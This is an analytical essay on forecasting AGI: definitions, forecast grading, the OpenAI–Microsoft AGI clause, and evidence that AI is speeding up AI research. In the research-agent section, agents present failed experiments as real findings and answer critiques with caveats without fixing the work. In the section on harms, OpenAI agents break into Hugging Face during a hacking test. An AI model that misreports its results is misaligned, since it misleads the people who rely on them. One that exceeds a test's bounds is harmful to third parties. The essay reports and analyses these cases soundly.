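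The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower event, the arrival of an AI that could take over the programming at an AI company (an *automated coder*). According to Lee, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median in April 2026 from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to the middle of 2030. They had shortened their estimate of the doubling time for AI's time horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. If an automated coder needed, say, ten more doublings, this change would bring it forward by 10 to 15 months. Outsiders can check this kind of forecast against each new measurement more easily than they can check the panel's 2050.

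| Event | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users | September 2027 |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 |
| Automated coder | Lifland | Mid-2030 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus users | November 2030 |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI Impacts survey | 2042 |
| AGI, if most of the panel agrees on it before 2100 | Superforecasters | 2047 |
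| AGI, if most of the panel agrees on it before 2100 | Experts | 2050 |
| Every occupation can be automated | AI Impacts survey | 2098 |

The dates mostly get later as the definitions get stricter, but the forecasters also change from row to row. Kokotajlo and Lifland would probably give an earlier date than the panel even if they used the panel's definition. The two AI Impacts dates are the best evidence for the effect of wording alone, because they come from the same survey.

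A loose definition can even put the date in the past. In October 2026 the technology publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said such a system already existed and another 24.3% expected one within two years. The sample is small, but the answers show that a date means little unless people agree on the event. In November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. Without his definition, it is unclear whether he disagrees with the expert panel or is forecasting an easier event.

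### How partial credit distorts the score

A forecaster's success rate depends on how partly correct predictions are counted. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next 12 months, and grades the previous year's himself. Lee reports that of last year's ten predictions, two came true, five came partly true and three failed. The success rate is 20% if only the two fully correct predictions count, 45% if the partly correct ones count as half, and 70% if they count in full.

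Benaich counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if it meets all of them. He had predicted that AI agents would handle more than 5% of large retailers' online sales and that advertising aimed at agents would reach $5 billion. People did start to shop through agents, and without those thresholds he could easily have called the prediction a success. He marked it as wrong because sales and advertising stayed below them.

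Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his predictions about technology, graded himself more generously. In a 2010 essay, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he counted 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", a success rate of 86%. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, later recruited volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for the same year, and they found roughly as many wrong as right. Differences in how the two gradings divided up the predictions can explain only a little of this gap. Kurzweil had an interest in the result, but he also knew what he had meant by each prediction, whereas the volunteers had only what he wrote.

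Partial credit can give the worse forecast a better score. The *Brier score*, a common way to grade probabilities, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. In the earlier example, AGI has four independent requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met. Anna ignores how these chances combine and gives AGI an 80% chance, while Ben multiplies them and gives it 41%. By the deadline, developers have met three of the four requirements.

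| Grading | Result | Anna (0.80) | Ben (0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Partial credit | 0.75 | 0.0025 | 0.12 |

Ben wins under all-or-nothing grading, and Anna wins easily under partial credit. On average, developers will meet 80% of the requirements whether or not the requirements are linked, so 80% is the right estimate of that share but not of the probability that AGI will arrive. The forecasters were estimating that probability, so a grader who gives partial credit is grading them on a different question.

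Partial credit is still useful if forecasters know about it in advance, or if the grader reports each requirement separately. A reader learns much more from "three of four requirements met, all but the robot" than from a score of 0 or 0.75.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, large sums of money depended on whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence covered only technology that came before AGI. OpenAI's published rules said that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's board could therefore cut Microsoft off from the company's best models by deciding that a vague condition had been met. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

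Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle whether AGI had been achieved. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023. They would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

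That number is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but profit is a poor measure of general intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product that everyone needs. It could also build a system that does every job and earn little, because competitors have built one too and prices have collapsed. The reported wording also refers to the *ability* to generate the profits, so the companies could still have disagreed, before the profits were earned, about whether a system met the definition.

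In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it had agreed with Microsoft to let an independent expert panel, rather than OpenAI, make the final decision on any declaration of AGI. The decision would also matter less, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI arrived first. But OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

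In February 2026 the companies said that their definition and process had not changed. Two months later they replaced the agreement. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison concludes from the wording that the clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same.

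The companies had tried using a board, a profit threshold and an expert panel to decide whether AGI had arrived before they settled on calendar dates. Both had good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, yet they found it easier to stop relying on the arrival of AGI than to agree on how to recognise it. They surely had commercial reasons too, since both gained the freedom to work with other companies.

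### What a usable forecast must state

Benaich's latest report, published in October 2026, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee objects that nobody will be able to grade this, because the report does not define AGI. One could reply that leaving the definition open is honest when experts disagree about it, but then the date gives readers nothing to check. A usable version would be longer and duller. The numbers here are invented:

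> As of 1 December 2026, there is a 25% chance that by 31 December 2028 a single AI system on public sale will be able to complete at least 90% of a fixed sample of 500 remote work projects. Paying clients must judge the work at least as good as an experienced professional's, and it must cost no more in total. Three named people with no stake in an AI company will run the test in January 2029, whether or not any developer claims success. They will publish the result for each type of work. If they cannot run the test, the forecast is void.

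This version specifies what the system must do, how well and at what price, and requires one system to do all of it. It gives a probability for a fixed date, so readers can compare it with other forecasts and with later revisions of the same forecast. It has no hidden condition such as "if AGI arrives before 2100". The judges have no reason to prefer either answer, and they will test the system even if no company cares about the result. The *Montezuma's Revenge* question lacks that guarantee of testing.

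The forecast also covers partial success. If the system completes 85% of the projects, the forecast event has not happened, but the published results will show which kinds of work it failed to do. People who prefer another definition of AGI can use the same results to check their own forecasts.

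## Does the arrival of partial AI bring full AGI closer?

Artificial hearts, supersonic airliners and quantum computers all worked in some form long ago, and none has fully met its goal yet. Today's AI is also a partial success, so a pessimist might expect it to stall in the same way, with decades of useful but incomplete systems before anyone builds AGI.

The three cases are a poor guide to how often a partly achieved technology stalls, because a search for technologies that are still incomplete after decades finds only the slow ones. Powered flight also began with a partial success, a 12-second hop in 1903, but such a search would miss it because the aeroplane was later completed. The three cases have also stalled to different degrees. Supersonic passenger travel stopped altogether, while the estimated size of a quantum computer that could break RSA-2048 has fallen sharply.

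### What a partial success does to the odds

Nearly every full goal has a partial version first, whether the rest takes five years or fifty. The arrival of the partial version is therefore weak evidence about the rest. Suppose that AI as capable as today's would exist by now with a probability of 90% if full AGI is near, and 70% if it is far away. Someone who starts with even odds should then conclude that

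P(near, given partial AI) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 56%

These numbers are invented, but any two similar probabilities give a small change.

A pessimist could reasonably reply that an observer is more likely to come across a partial technology when the full version is far away, because slow technologies stay partial for longer. One that takes fifty years to get from partial to full spends ten times as long in AI's current condition as one that takes five. Swapping the 90% and the 70% to reflect this lowers the estimate from 56% to 44%. That is still close to even odds, so what the partial systems do next matters much more.

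### Revenue, and AI that helps to build AI

AI developers have more money for the remaining work than the developers of artificial hearts ever had. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and faster at Anthropic. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts Anthropic's annualised growth at 8,400% and points out that its revenue would equal world GDP in 2028 at that rate. Such growth can't continue for long. Investors still fund most of the developers' spending, so the money also depends on what investors expect AI to become.

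Unlike an assist pump, AI can also do some of the remaining work itself. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 designed by the research group Epoch AI. At that level, Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

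To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff and AI did the work, and separate Claude models graded the level of automation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026). Claude models could be too generous when grading Anthropic's own AI, but that bias would need to have grown a lot since February to explain the whole rise.

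Even if the 26% figure is accurate, how much faster research goes also depends on how long the rest of the work takes. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The parts of a process that stay slow limit how much the whole can speed up, a principle known as Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

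OpenAI makes a similar claim. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. This is compatible with the definition, which includes human direction, but it means that the company still needs people for tasks much shorter than a few days.

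By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of the human research staff. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities.

### How much faster is AI research?

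The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

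METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be about 1.2 times its earlier level. AI would then be multiplying the pace by about 1.7, a little short of doubling it. Anthropic's estimates of the overall acceleration had been lower. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives them as at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in that for Haiku 5.5.

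These figures are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds that the benchmark tasks are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison.

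Outsiders also have to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal by saying that publishing the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is plausible, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, as he acknowledged.

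AI is fairly clearly speeding up research at Anthropic, though the size of the speedup is much less certain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Research that doubles in speed may then stay at that speed. Cunningham and his fellow economists ask when it would keep getting faster, even without more people or chips. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. It would depend on a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds still better algorithms.

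The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

Each number is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and companies' research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at about 6.5, using a measure of capability based on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The second therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

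The rate so far seems lower than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

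The economists think the fourfold figure is too high but that the gain per point is increasing. In a newer survey, from October, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, roughly double what employees reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At the threshold of 15% a point, productivity doubles in five points. If the employees' answers were accurate and the gains carried over fully to the company's research, the condition would hold as long as the newer model was less than five points ahead of Mythos 5.

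That condition is very uncertain. METR considers the answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them quickly in informal polls and because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Cunningham and one other of the nine economists also work at METR, so the paper and METR's assessment are not fully independent.

The acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total would fall from $100 million to $50 million and then stop falling. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

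The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because progress shows no sign of flattening. This is only weak evidence against a stall, since growth that will eventually level off can look exponential for much of its early rise.

The distinction in the economists' paper that matters most for dating AGI is between narrow and broad capabilities. The feedback loop needs only the narrow skills that improve algorithms. AI could become much better at these, and at mathematics and programming, without learning to do most other work. Narrow progress could still lead to broader capabilities. For example, an AI system tasked with raising a benchmark score might discover how to let models keep learning after training, which is one of the main abilities AI still needs to become AGI.

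### What happened when agents tried open-ended research

Engineers can usually check whether a program runs faster, but it is much harder to check whether a research idea is worth pursuing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the harder kind of work by giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers by human researchers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

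The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas similar to those of the original authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and finished with time to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent.

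The agents could often find out what was wrong by asking other AI systems for reviews. None of the dozens of reviews recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments. Mollick found a similar weakness in Claude Fable, which answered criticism by making its paper longer.

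The study covers only two papers. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Newer models might do better. A second run on one question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the problem was probably not specific to Claude.

These results are consistent with METR's. If AI speeds up the engineering and people supply the judgement, research can go much faster even while AI cannot do it alone. The more AI's judgement improves along with its engineering, the more the feedback loop helps with AGI's remaining requirements. Kirgis and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the two improve together, since their agents were already excellent engineers and still chose poor experiments.

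### Could partial AI slow things down?

Most patients who might have received a total artificial heart got an assist pump instead. Most employers who might have bought full AGI could likewise settle for cheap, partial AI. If partial AI lets two people do a task that used to take ten, a firm saves eight salaries, and an AI that needs no people would save only two more.

Saving salaries is only part of the attraction, however. Agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of each session waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. An agent that never had to wait could do up to five times as much in the same session. Firms can get some of this gain by giving each employee more agents, but an employee can only keep track of so many. A firm with good agents therefore has a strong reason to want agents that need less supervision, unlike a heart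 patient with a good assist pump, who has little use for a second machine.

Competition also encourages developers to work on some of the missing requirements. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that by March 2026 the best models of four companies were within 25 points of one another in a ranking based on human votes, and that this had shifted competition towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. AGI has to be reliable and affordable, so work on reliability and cost brings it closer, though tuning a model for one profession may not.

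As with artificial hearts, the standard may also rise, because AGI would have to compete with people who work with AI. Suppose that accountants alone do 70% of a set of tasks correctly, an AI alone does 80%, and accountants with AI do 90%. The AI then does better than unaided accountants but worse than the ones firms actually employ. OpenAI's definition does not specify whether the people may use AI, so either comparison seems legitimate. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, the standard is people's own abilities, so it does not rise. A higher standard would change the date of AGI mainly by changing what counts as AGI, since the technology is the same either way.

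Harm from partial systems could delay AGI more directly, much as Concorde's sonic booms led governments to close routes. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for all leading developers to slow down. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

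So far, restrictions have partly moved work to other models instead of stopping it. In August, OpenAI limited researchers' use of GPT-6 Astra to more secure conditions. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI tracked, but researchers used more for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Limiting one model may therefore delay AGI much less than limiting total computing power would.

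### Many services instead of one AGI

Partial systems might also leave almost no demand for a single AGI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that many specialised AI services, each with a limited task, could together do any intellectual work people wanted. One would translate, another would design circuits, and others would develop new services to fill gaps. The collection could become extremely capable though no part of it was a general agent.

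Developers found it easier to train one broad model and adapt it than to build a separate system for every task. But companies often still use the broad model as Drexler imagined, by giving many copies limited jobs. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August, Mint reports.

The harder problem for his view is that something has to divide up the work, notice when the pieces do not fit, and decide whether to start again. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues were worst at this. They had services for coding, searching and reviewing, and more services would have helped only if one of them had better judgement. A service that could manage any project well would be close to an AGI.

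Drexler may still be right about the form AI will take. OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems" in its definition of AGI, so a collection of services might qualify. Both Metaculus questions require a single system, so the same collection could do most of the world's intellectual work without resolving either question.

### Is AGI a milestone at all?

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that the arrival of AGI would not tell businesses or governments what to do. They argue that no event would show AGI had arrived as clearly as the first nuclear explosion showed what the weapon could do. They also expect the economic effects to depend on how organisations adopt AI, a process that can take decades, and do not think any level of general ability would trigger sudden effects.

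Their argument is strong for most of the economy. A hospital has to change its procedures, train its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes before it can rely on even an excellent AI system. The argument is weaker for AI research, because a developer can use a new model internally the day training ends. If AI could do all of this research, progress could speed up long before most hospitals had changed anything. The experiment with the two rejected papers, which Narayanan and Kapoor helped run, suggests that AI could not yet do all of it by the summer of 2026.

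A particular ability can be a milestone even if AGI is not one. OpenAI's safety rules rate a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, early evidence that OpenAI's model Astra might be at this level led to restrictions on where researchers could use it. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, then released the model with limits on what most customers could do. Yet Astra was much weaker at office automation.

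AI can have consequences before AGI arrives. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs an AI that is good at hacking, whether or not it can manage a year-long project. Partial artificial hearts and slow airliners had effects roughly in proportion to the need they served. But an uneven AI system can have very large effects, good or bad, through its best ability, even if its worst ability keeps it from being an AGI.

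### Telling a stall from steady progress

To judge whether AI is about to stall, researchers need to measure the abilities it still lacks. Rising scores on mathematics and programming tests cannot show whether a stall is near, because AI is already strong in these subjects.

| Missing ability | What to measure | Sign of a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Research judgement | Scores that the original authors give to agents' papers, with new unpublished questions each time | Rejections continue while coding scores rise |
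| Working without help | Share of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that needed a human intervention | Still more than half after several new models |
| Learning on the job | How quickly mistakes become rarer over months of corrections, compared with a new employee | The same mistakes keep returning |
| Handling messy situations | Results when AI runs a real business for a year, compared with a human manager | Longer trials fail for the same reasons as short ones |
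| Speeding up research | Gain in research productivity for each point on Epoch AI's index | The gain stays near 9% or falls |

Researchers have begun to make some of these measurements. Wiblin describes simulated vending machines, a group of agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers the gap between tidy and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. These trials are still few and unusual, so repeating the same ones with each new model would help.

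For the last row of the table, Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomised trials of how much a more capable model helps researchers. They also want developers to publish how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, which outsiders cannot work out from public tests. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

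A good measurement could shift the odds much more than the arrival of partial AI did. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents' scores for research judgement have an 80% chance of rising clearly within a year if AGI is near, and a 30% chance if it is far away. Someone who starts with a 56% estimate that AGI is near should move to about 77% if the scores rise and to about 27% if they do not.
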